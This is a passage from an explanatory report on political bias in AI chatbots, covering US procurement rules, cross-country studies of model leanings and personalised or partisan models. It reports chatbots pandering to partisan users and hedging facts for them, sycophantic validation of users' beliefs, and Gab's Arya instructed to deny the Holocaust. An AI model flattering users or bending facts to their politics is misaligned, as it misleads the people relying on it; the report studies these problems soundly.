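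Contractors have a more practical objection, which is that many of them sell software built on another company's model and can't control how that company trained it. A contractors' coalition told GSA that its members could not generally "guarantee model neutrality", according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir, which sells data software to the government, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a third party's system. BSA, a software industry group, called the implementation of the principles "infeasible". The change from "ensure" to "reasonable efforts" partly answers this objection, since a contractor can now comply without promising a result that nobody knows how to guarantee.

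Some critics think the rules are too lenient. Hickok (2026) argued in Lawfare that the December memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts. Companies' tests use different reference points, so a vendor could give an agency the test on which its model looks best. Without a common test or a pass mark, an official comparing two vendors may be unable to tell which model is less biased.

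### How companies responded

The order pressured companies to show they were neutral, whether or not they changed their models. In November 2025, after the White House adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, the company published its test of even-handedness and details of Claude's system prompt. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, reports that Anthropic used the prompt to tell Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms, and aim to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing a view so well that people who hold it would accept the description as their own. Anthropic says it had trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, so the order can't have been the original reason for this training.

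By late 2025, the pressure had not visibly moved most models to the right. In Brookings's quizzes, the mainstream chatbots other than Grok still leaned left when they answered, although Gemini and the newest Claude model mostly refused. A refusal may itself be a response to political pressure, but it counts as missing data in a quiz. The researchers also ran the quizzes before the budget office issued its memo, so the results don't measure the effect of the contract terms.

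Conservatives continued to complain about bias, and in 2026 Fox News reported that the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, considered chatbots too biased to trust as news sources. When asked for the latest news about a Democratic Senate candidate's campaign, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude gave little or no space to his offensive old Reddit posts. Grok credited Fox's report on the posts, and the watchdog praised it for letting users see its sources. Google replied that Gemini is designed not to favour any ideology or candidate.

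One question about one candidate is weak evidence of a general slant, particularly since the Fox report was only days old. Another of the watchdog's examples may not have been political. In January 2026, ChatGPT denied that anyone had assassinated the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, who had been killed the previous September. A model could make the same mistake about any recent death if its training data ended before the death and it did not search the web. Still, a conservative reader had good reason to be offended, and could not have known whether the error came from political bias or outdated training data.

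### Do complaints from both sides prove balance?

People on the left and the right can both complain about a politically tilted model, so a company that is criticized by GLAAD one month and the Media Research Center the next shouldn't assume that its model is somewhere in the middle.

Complaints from both sides don't by themselves show a company whether dissatisfaction with its model is evenly split. Suppose a model has 1,000 users on each side of politics, and 60% of one side and 15% of the other think it is biased against them. Dissatisfaction is four times as common on the first side, and the company could hear 600 complaints from that side and 150 from the other. If the company changes the model until 30% of each side is dissatisfied, both sides will still complain.

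A model with a large audience will almost inevitably draw complaints from both sides. If each of 1,000 users on one side independently had a 1% chance of being dissatisfied, the probability that none of them would be is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Balanced and badly tilted models will therefore both draw some complaints from each side, so the existence of those complaints doesn't help anyone tell which kind a model is.

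Equal numbers of complaints would be only slightly better evidence. People differ in how readily they complain, perhaps because an organised group or a politician has encouraged them. Suppose one in ten of the 600 dissatisfied users on the first side writes to the company, and four in ten of the 150 on the second side do. The company receives 60 letters from each side and may conclude that its model is balanced, although users on the first side are still four times as likely to be dissatisfied.

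A difference in dissatisfaction between two political sides doesn't prove that a model is tilted. One side may distrust AI or technology companies in general and would dislike almost any answer. Suppose 60% of the first side and 15% of the second call a model's answers biased. The company then shows both sides a set of answers that treat opposing views equally, and 50% of the first side and 10% of the second still call them biased. The model's own answers add only 10 points of dissatisfaction on the first side and 5 on the second, so 40 points of the 45-point gap would come from the audience. A company needs a comparison like this before it can attribute the whole gap to its model.

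Averages across topics can also hide bias on individual topics. If 60% of conservatives and 15% of liberals object to the answers on immigration, and the figures are reversed for school vouchers, then 37.5% of each group objects on average. The model looks balanced overall but is lopsided on both topics. Grok's default responses had a milder version of this pattern in the study by Stray and colleagues.

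The more informative method is to ask a random sample of people from each side to judge the same answers, topic by topic, without knowing which company's model wrote them. Both large rating studies concealed the models' names. But counting complaints cannot settle a factual dispute. If Llama 4 misrepresented the medical evidence on conversion therapy, a similar number of conservative complaints about its answers on taxes would not have made that answer more accurate.

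### Is there a law of opposite complaints?

These cases suggest that correcting a model doesn't always bring equal complaints from the other side, so a company can sometimes do better than choose whom to disappoint. Google's critics and supporters could both have accepted accurate pictures of the founding fathers. The outcry over Grok's praise of Hitler did not come from people who wanted a more left-wing chatbot. GSA's final clause drew less criticism from civil liberties groups than its drafts had, because the agency removed much of the language the groups objected to.

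Crude methods caused most of the trouble in the Google and Grok cases. Google's rule to vary people's appearance had no exception for historical images, and Grok's instruction to match other users' tone had no exception for extremists. More testing before release might have caught both problems. Axios calls added instructions a blunt tool, and the training experiments suggest fine-tuning can be blunt too, since a few dozen examples on one subject can change answers on many others.

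Some conflicts would remain after better testing. People who want a model to present DEI as a fair principle and people who want it to treat DEI as a dogma can't both get their preferred answer, though a balanced response may satisfy many of them. Correcting a model's slant can help both sides at first. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed models to be neutral, readers saw less slant and were more satisfied. But once both sides are about equally satisfied, a company that pushes the model further will gain approval from one side only by losing it from the other.

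Famous cases are also a poor guide to how often corrections backfire, because they became famous by going wrong. A change that reduced complaints on both sides would rarely make the news. Gemini had one of the most embarrassing failures of 2024, yet by May 2025 American readers saw almost no slant on average in the text of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To find out whether opposite complaints are typical, researchers would need to survey both sides about the same questions before and after many corrections, including those that attracted no attention. The New York Times came closest when it compared two versions of Grok, but it measured how far the answers had moved, not whether conservatives and liberals found them fairer.

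## How does the judgement of bias change across countries and languages?

Most of the evidence so far uses American parties or American readers as its reference point. Parties in other countries disagree about different things, so an answer that seems left-wing or right-wing in the United States may not seem so elsewhere. A chatbot that favoured tax-funded health care for everyone would be considered left-wing in the United States. It would not be in Sweden, which already has such a system and where the parties argue mainly about who should run it. Similarly, many Americans would call opposition to a third legal gender conservative, but in Sweden the Social Democrats, who lead the left bloc, reject the idea as firmly as the right-wing Moderates do, while the liberal Centre Party fully supports it.

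### Six models and the Swedish election

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models in the weeks before Sweden's election of 13 September 2026. They took 97 policy propositions from three voting-advice websites, which match voters with parties by comparing their answers, and added ten of their own. They combined each proposition with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and social media captions, and worded each request in neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions. This made 148,302 requests, all in Swedish.

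Another model labelled each text on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", which the researchers converted to scores from 2 to −2. For each issue, they averaged the scores for the neutrally worded requests and compared the average with each party's position. If a model averaged 0.5 on an issue and a party stood at −2, the distance was 2.5. The table gives the average distance over 97 issues for four of the eight parties, from left to right.

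| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) found that the Social Democrats were closest to all six models, though for Grok, the exception in the title, the Moderates were almost as close. No model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

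Grok differed most from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. It tended to support making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (1.22, against an average of −0.03 for the others). It opposed a third legal gender (−0.46 against 0.83) and strongly supported repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (1.92 against 0.79). Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, told Chalmers University of Technology that Musk had said he wanted Grok to be closer to his own views, and that more of those values appeared in its texts.

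The "middle" in this study partly depends on how distance is measured. The websites' scale has no neutral option, so every party stands either 1 or 2 points from zero on every issue. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and all 48 distances in the study fall within that range. GPT came closest to this pattern, with at least half of its texts neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 issues.

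The other models often argued for whatever the proposition proposed. On average, the five models besides Grok supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, although the Christian Democrats and Sweden Democrats want the repeal and reject a third gender. The wording of the requests may explain this, since the researchers' example of a neutral request, an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", already invites agreement. A model that agrees with left-wing and right-wing propositions alike will look centrist on average even if every essay is one-sided. All the models received the same requests, so Grok's different answers on migration and gender are more informative than any model's distance from a party. The researchers had not yet finished checking the labels against human judgement.

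Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American test all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the difference between the American and Swedish results reflects Swedish politics, which is further left on taxes and welfare. That is plausible, but the number of parties also matters. A model with any lean is nearer to one party in a two-party system, whereas Sweden has eight parties, several of them close to the middle, and small differences between them are hard to detect.

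### Denmark, three parliaments and the Swiss ballot

The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* describes a test of several leading models by Stephanie Brandl and two colleagues. In February and March 2026, they gave the models statements from Danish candidate tests. The models' answers placed them at the centre or to the left of it, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

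The team then built fictitious voters from the answers of real candidates and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some chatbots never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. The three favoured parties are far apart politically, so a left lean can't explain the pattern. The models' training data may have covered some Danish parties better than others; Brandl points out that it came mostly from English-language sources. An even split between parties would be a poor standard here, because the natural right answer for each fictitious voter is the party of the candidate whose views the researchers borrowed.

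In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), Chen, Burakowski and colleagues tested models on real parliamentary motions instead of questionnaires. The models had to answer "for" or "against" on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions, and could also abstain on the Spanish ones. In all three countries, they agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right parties. On a map of Dutch party positions, however, the models were closer on social questions to moderately traditional parties, such as the Christian Democrats, than to progressive ones.

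Agreement rates like these can mislead, because a model that tends to answer "for" will agree most with whichever parties vote for the most motions. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by changing only the party said to have proposed each motion. Most models became less willing to support a motion when it was attributed to a party on the right, and GPT-4o mini did so strongly in all three countries. This is good evidence that these models treat parties unequally, but most of them were small or old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and current chatbots may behave differently.

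Switzerland offers the best test of how far the method determines the result. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, first gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. He then gave flagship models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to answer yes or no. On these, the eight models that answered often enough to analyse agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. On average, they favoured the Social Democrats over the Centre party by 4 percentage points on the questionnaire, but favoured the Centre by 22 points on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its position on the referendums.

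A tendency to say no is a simpler explanation than a change of politics. Grok answered yes to only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral to 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that tends to reject change will agree with them less often even if it favours neither left nor right. This is the reverse of the Swedish problem, where a model could look centrist by agreeing with every proposition.

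GPT-5.4 was almost perfectly neutral when measured against another reference point, the majority of voters, since it matched the result of 47 referendums. It may have memorized some of those results from its training data. Barmettler found no significant drop in the models' agreement with voters on referendums held after their release, but there were too few such referendums to rule out memorization.

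| Study | What the models had to do | Standard of comparison | Where the models came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues | Write essays, speeches and posts | Positions of eight parties | Near the middle, Grok further right on some issues |
| Denmark, University of Copenhagen | React to candidate-test statements | Two political axes | At or left of the centre |
| Netherlands, Norway and Spain, Chen and colleagues | Vote on motions | Parties' recorded votes | Closest to left-wing and green parties |
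| Switzerland, Barmettler | Answer a questionnaire | Answers of members of parliament | Closest to the left |
| Switzerland, Barmettler | Vote on referendums | Parties' recommendations | Closest to the centre and centre-right |

The two Swiss results differ from each other as much as the Swedish and American results do, so these studies don't show that chatbots lean left in America but not in Europe. The European researchers also measured lean, not the slant that readers perceive. To find out how much a reader's country matters, researchers would have to show translations of the same answers to people in both places, which none of these four teams did.

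### Comparing a model with a country's values

To judge bias outside the United States, researchers compare models with national values as well as political parties. They usually take these values from international polls such as the World Values Survey, which for decades has asked people in many countries about religion, family, authority and similar subjects. They ask a model the same questions and find the country whose answers are most similar to the model's.

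Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built a standard set of 2,556 such questions, called GlobalOpinionQA, from that survey and Pew's international polls. For each question they recorded the probability P that the model gave to each option and the share Q of a country's respondents who chose it. With M as the average of P and Q, the similarity is:

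similarity = 1 − √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With base-2 logarithms, the similarity runs from 0 for answers that never overlap to 1 for identical ones. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, but 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If everyone else preferred democracy, the model's similarity is about 0.55 to the United States and 0.22 to Russia. The model is much closer to American opinion, but it would still misrepresent about two in five Americans.

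On average across the questions, the Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers closest to those of people who speak those languages. Telling it to answer as someone from a particular country did shift its answers, sometimes toward stereotypes. Told to answer as a Russian, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, but only about 31% of Russians did.

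*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) also found that answers from five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, reflected values like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. With the more recent models, naming a country in the prompt brought the answers closer to that country's survey results for 71–81% of countries and territories.

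Later evidence on whether models can tell countries apart is mixed. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models with national values on six dimensions and found that the models placed different countries close together, near the middle. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, got better results from newer models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8). They asked each model to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey, then mapped the estimates on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to self-expression.

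When the question named a country, the models were 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest survey position. This is fairly accurate, given that the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. When the question mentioned only "a population of adults", they were 0.49 to 0.62 units away. The average error for each country ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five worst results were for East and Southeast Asia.

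Many of the estimates were also out of date. Gemini's estimates for a country best matched a survey that was, on average, 4.5 years older than the latest one. For Claude, the gap was 7 years. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced only about half to two-thirds of the change. Adding the year to the question didn't help. A developer who takes the average citizen as the reference point could therefore aim for views that the public no longer holds.

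These results concern how well a model describes a country, which is different from how it responds by default. A model may accurately describe what most Iranians think about divorce and still give an Iranian user advice that an American would find more natural. But a user who disagrees with most people in their country may not want an answer that assumes the national average either.

Such surveys also may not measure anything stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to five leading models of the time and changed only the format, such as by reversing the order of the options or having the model reply with a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. A finding that a model is "closest to Germany" could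 therefore depend on whether "very important" came first or last. They also found that a model's resemblance to a culture on a few dimensions was a poor guide to its resemblance on the others.

Daryani and colleagues reduced this problem by asking each model for percentages rather than a single choice and averaging ten attempts. They cite earlier work in which rewording the request hardly changed such percentages. Their method makes the estimates for named countries more trustworthy, but it can't show what a model would tell a user who simply asked for advice.

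### The maker's country and the language of the question

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) used a request that people might really make, rather than a questionnaire. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. In a new conversation, the same model then judged how favourable its description was.

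Both the language and the maker's region made a difference, and models from Arabic countries differed most from the rest. The effects of language and region also added up. For example, American models answering in English were more favourable than Chinese models answering in Chinese to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and less favourable to leaders of China, the Soviet Union, Russia and North Korea. Each model judged its own text, so some of the gap may come from the judging rather than the descriptions. Models from the same country differed too. Google's was more favourable than xAI's to figures associated with inclusion and equality, and Baidu's was more favourable than Alibaba's to those associated with central planning.

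Barmettler found no such effect of the maker's country on the Swiss questionnaire, where Chinese and Western models gave much the same answers. The two findings are compatible if makers mainly influence answers on subjects that matter to their governments. The Chinese government, for example, has little reason to care about a Swiss minimum wage. Bladon and Bent's results also suggest this explanation, since the preference for China that Qwen acquired in tuning appeared in disputes between countries. But Buyl and colleagues tested models from 2024 and could not establish what caused the differences, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

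The effect of language is easier to isolate in the Swiss referendums, because the government publishes its own text in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, Llama 4 Maverick on 58% and Mistral Large on 50%. Llama answered yes to 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian. The models were probably less reliable in some languages. They were not adapting to local opinion, since the shifts did not follow the real divide between German-speaking and French-speaking voters. Two neighbours who ask a chatbot the same question in different languages could therefore get opposite recommendations, and each might suspect a political motive.

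### When governments disagree about the right answer

A government that dislikes an answer, unlike a reader, can fine the company or block its product. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They also forbid content that incites separatism or undermines national unity. Answers are therefore judged against the state's position, and even one that presents that position alongside an opposing view may not comply.

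In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The US government may therefore count an answer as a defect when the Chinese government requires it.

Democratic governments can object to an answer too. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. It replied that critics had accused him of policies that some experts called fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, said the answer broke Indian law, and Google said it had acted quickly to address the problem. Gemini had attributed the accusation to others, as a newspaper might. But it had sidestepped a similar question about Donald Trump, so it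 also failed to treat the two leaders equally.

An American left-right scale would help little in judging such complaints. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Western Politics*, had six models choose the more plausible of two sentences that differed only in the party or leader named. Modi's party, the BJP, had both the most positive and the most negative associations of any Indian party. Because the models had to choose, this is weak evidence of what users see, but it suggests that an average score could hide strong positive and negative associations.

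The question of whether Taiwan is part of China is harder to resolve than the Gemini case. A balanced answer would cover Beijing's view that the island is Chinese territory, the Taiwanese government's rejection of that claim, and the fact that Taiwan has its own elected government, armed forces and currency. It would also include the facts that most countries have no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan and that the United States acknowledges Beijing's position without endorsing it.

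That response would probably satisfy an American official looking for Chinese state narratives. It would be risky in China, because the state considers Taiwan's status settled and a regulator could say that treating it as an open question undermines national unity. If the company wrote only that Taiwan has always been an inalienable part of China, the response would meet the Chinese requirement but give the American official a clear example of a state narrative. A response limited to uncontested facts, such as the island's population and location, might satisfy both authorities, but it wouldn't answer the user's question.

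Maximum equal approval does not resolve conflicts with the law either. A reader who gives the balanced response a middling score still counts towards its success, but a legal ban allows no partial approval. The law may also differ from public opinion, so a company could break the rules by publishing the balanced response in China even if most Chinese readers found it fair.

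## Would personalised or openly partisan models solve the problem?

If no single answer satisfies everyone, different people could get different answers. A model could adapt to each user, using known or inferred information about them. Users could instead choose settings that control how the model answers. Or several companies could sell models with open political sympathies, much like those of newspapers, and people could pick the one they like.

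Personalised and partisan designs differ mainly in who chooses the model's political slant. A model that adapts automatically guesses the user's politics, often without telling them. Settings let users choose for themselves. In a market of partisan models, each company chooses its model's slant, and customers can only choose between products. Adaptation and settings also give up uniform neutrality, under which everyone gets roughly the same answer, so two neighbours could each think their own answer fair and still be annoyed to see the other's.

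### ChatGPT's memory and the midterms

The best argument for automatic adaptation is that a useful answer often depends on the person. Someone who has told a chatbot about her insulin bills may want to know first where the candidates stand on drug prices, and she shouldn't have to change a setting to get that. The risk is that the system also infers which party she probably supports and tells her what that party's voters like to hear.

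The most realistic evidence comes from the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit run from Princeton. In the last four days before the November midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine installed a browser extension that put election questions to their own accounts. The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The participants had told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told which answers had used memory.

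ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. If the shift was the same size for both parties, memory moved the answers given to Democrats and Republicans less than 0.2 points apart.

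ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only two of its 576 replies to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. A week earlier, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, had reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates, but the Convovo test showed that how often they do so depends heavily on how people ask. The researchers who studied ChatGPT's replies found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so they think the slant came from what the answers emphasised. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes their finding that answers with memory were only 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

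A shift towards the user's party can sometimes make an answer more balanced. In one of the two published examples, a Republican in Ohio asked whom to vote for and said that drug costs mattered most. The judges rated the answer −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. In the other, the user was a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. The judges rated the answer 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, when it recommended the Democratic candidate. If a model's default responses lean left, adaptation may therefore reduce the slant in answers to conservatives and increase it in answers to liberals.

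Both examples are far larger than the average effect, which is small. The researchers say their analysis is preliminary and the numbers may change. The audit may also understate the total effect of personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. Language models rated the answers, so the audit doesn't show whether users thought their personalised answers were fairer.

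### When the user's politics are obvious

Researchers have found larger differences when they made the user's politics clear. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on abortion, guns, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They did this either through custom instructions, which are standing notes written by the user, or by chatting until ChatGPT saved the opinions to memory. Then they asked it eight questions on other topics.

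When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT with Republican instructions suggested church programmes, less regulation and secure borders. With Democratic instructions, it suggested universal education, action on climate change and support for civil liberties groups. Its answers about the effects of climate change and recent scientific news hardly differed.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also counted how many distinct words each pair of answers shared. The answers ChatGPT gave with no information about the user were most similar to those it gave with the Democratic instructions, which the researchers took as support for earlier findings of a left lean. But this measure is weak, because the two sets of Republican answers, one from instructions and one from memory, overlapped by 0.23 on average, slightly less than either did with the Democratic answers (0.24 to 0.25). The researchers asked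 most questions only once in each condition, so chance may explain much of the difference in wording, though it is a less likely explanation for the border barriers and church programmes.

For *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) ran many more conversations, in which a DeepSeek model played five characters, from a right-wing populist to a progressive activist, and argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. They report that the chatbots moved towards the character's starting view in 60–90% of conversations. One measure of agreement relied on the DeepSeek model to decide when it had won the argument, so that measure may reflect DeepSeek's judgement as well as the chatbots' behaviour.

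The strongest objection to adaptation is that people could end up accepting different facts. Bisbee and colleagues tested this by asking factual questions at the end of each conversation. Asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave the right-wing populist a plain "no" in about 60–70% of replies, compared with over 85% for centrists and liberals. In the softer replies, it typically mentioned "concerns" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. On whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no to almost everyone, and neither chatbot changed its explanation of global warming much. The chatbots therefore seem to adapt their factual answers mainly where they can hedge without saying something false.

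Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper limit, because their characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. That may be why the Princeton audit, which used real accounts, found a much smaller effect. There is also some evidence that chatbots moderate strong partisans. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports a Financial Times analysis in which chatbots drew hardliners on both sides away from the extremes, even when they had information about the user's politics. Grok pulled people towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left.

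Adaptation doesn't remove the company's influence either, since a model can adapt to one side more than the other. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one, Grok 4.3, still accommodated conservative users on abortion but no longer accommodated liberal ones. A liberal user couldn't easily notice this. People also may not be looking for slant. Columbia Journalism Review describes interviews with 20 people who all preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought AI was less biased.

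### Settings that users control

A setting avoids the problem of hidden inference, because users know what they asked for and can change it. It also suits people whose opinions don't follow party lines, like most participants in the study by Stray and colleagues. A two-way choice on each of that study's 20 issues would allow more than a million combinations (2²⁰), more than any market of partisan products could offer.

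When OpenAI proposed in 2023 to let users adjust a model's values within limits, it accepted that this would mean allowing answers that the company itself strongly disagreed with. It also warned that too much customisation could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Somebody still has to set the limits, and a user whose preferred answer falls outside them may call the limits biased. The model also needs a default response for users who don't change the settings, and people will still disagree about whether that default is biased.

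A setting can also do more than the user intended. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models questions about the 2026 midterms in 3,000 trials, changing only a short note about the user while keeping the questions and search results the same. When the note expressed a preference for a particular publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33–39 percentage points more often, as such a user would want. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media shifted citations to the political right. It also raised the citation of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points, which many people who distrust mainstream media would not want.

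### The case for a market of partisan models

Andrew Hall told Harrison that separate models for different political views seemed like a good idea because they would lower the stakes. No company would seem to be dictating values to everyone, and people would feel less coerced. An openly conservative or progressive model would also be more transparent than a supposedly neutral one with a hidden lean, and its users could allow for the slant.

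Openly partisan chatbots do not necessarily deepen hostility between the parties. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to chatbots openly labelled as Democrats or Republicans, which either agreed or disagreed with them. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied expectations, for example by agreeing with a participant from the other party. But a company selling a partisan chatbot may have little reason to make it defy users' expectations. Hall himself asked whether it was good for people to choose an AI that "only tells you things you already believe".

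A partisan product can also replace facts with falsehoods, as Gab's Arya did. Its instructions in early 2024 were to believe that "the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and to oppose vaccines, as Gilbert reported in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*. Arya told WIRED that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election and that climate change was not real. These claims depart much further from the truth than the hedging that Bisbee and colleagues found, and Gab put at least some of them in deliberately.

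A market of partisan models would also sort people by party, even though many disagree with their party on particular issues. About half of Democrats favour the death penalty, so a progressive chatbot that always argued for abolition would disappoint roughly half of its likely users, and some of them would presumably complain that it was biased.

### Conservative products that lean left

So far, the conservative products have not reliably given conservative answers. When Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, Arya came out furthest right on both scales of the Political Compass and in the most right-wing group on Pew's quiz. It rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or declined to answer. But Brookings asked every question three times, and Arya's answers varied on 42.5% of them.

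Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on the AI search engine Perplexity. The chatbot's operators seemed to have changed little except its sources. It cited only a few outlets, all conservative-leaning, and often cited articles that had little to do with the question. For example, when Brookings asked about public funding for broadcasters, it cited an article on the Chinese Communist Party. It still scored left of centre on both quizzes.

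However, in the short written answers that Schaul collected in 2026, Arya argued for the left far more often than for the right. This is hard to reconcile with the quiz results or with the claim by Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, that Arya was the only model to test consistently on the right. Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, quotes that claim from a promotional email. Gab may have changed the model between the tests, or Arya's conservatism may have depended on hidden instructions like those of 2024, which Schaul's own system prompt could have replaced. Gab has published nothing about Arya's training that would explain the difference.

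A model's score on a political quiz seems much easier to change than its politics throughout. Rozado's RightWingGPT moved right on such tests after only modest tuning. Musk's company appears to have changed Grok's answers on selected subjects. According to The Decoder, Grok's answers in the Post's test leaned exclusively right on trans rights, which matches Musk's public views, but leaned left on many other topics. The Decoder suggests that Grok was trained on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their answers. A developer that starts from such a model has to change its answers on thousands of subjects, including many that nobody thought to test. A conservative who buys a conservative chatbot may therefore still find it slanted to the left.

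### Do people want a chatbot that agrees with them?

All three designs seem most attractive if people want answers that match their politics. Hall's participants rated unslanted answers highly, which suggests that many don't, and Hall told Schaul that people liked it when a model made the effort to describe all the arguments. Stray and colleagues found that people approved of balanced responses only slightly less than responses that argued their own side.

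But people may behave differently when they choose a chatbot than when they rate an anonymous answer. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) describes a study in which participants could choose a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Most partisans therefore preferred their own side's chatbot to the other side's, but this doesn't show that they would prefer it to a balanced one.

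Flattery is a more serious challenge to Hall's conclusion. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic chatbots validated users' beliefs almost 50% more than other people did, and users trusted and preferred them. Those conversations were about users' own beliefs, whereas Hall's participants mostly rated answers to questions the researchers had chosen. Someone may prefer a balanced account of tariffs and still enjoy being told they were right in an argument with their brother. A company that adjusts its model to users' ratings of their conversations could therefore make it more flattering than those users would choose in a settings menu.

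## What can a developer of one general model aim for?

A company that lets users adjust its model still has to choose a default response. If it offers everyone the same model, it has to choose a default for people of all political views. Fisher and colleagues think complete neutrality is impossible, but they describe eight techniques for approximating it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a system's behaviour across many users and topics, and one to the whole range of systems available.

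### Four ways to answer one question

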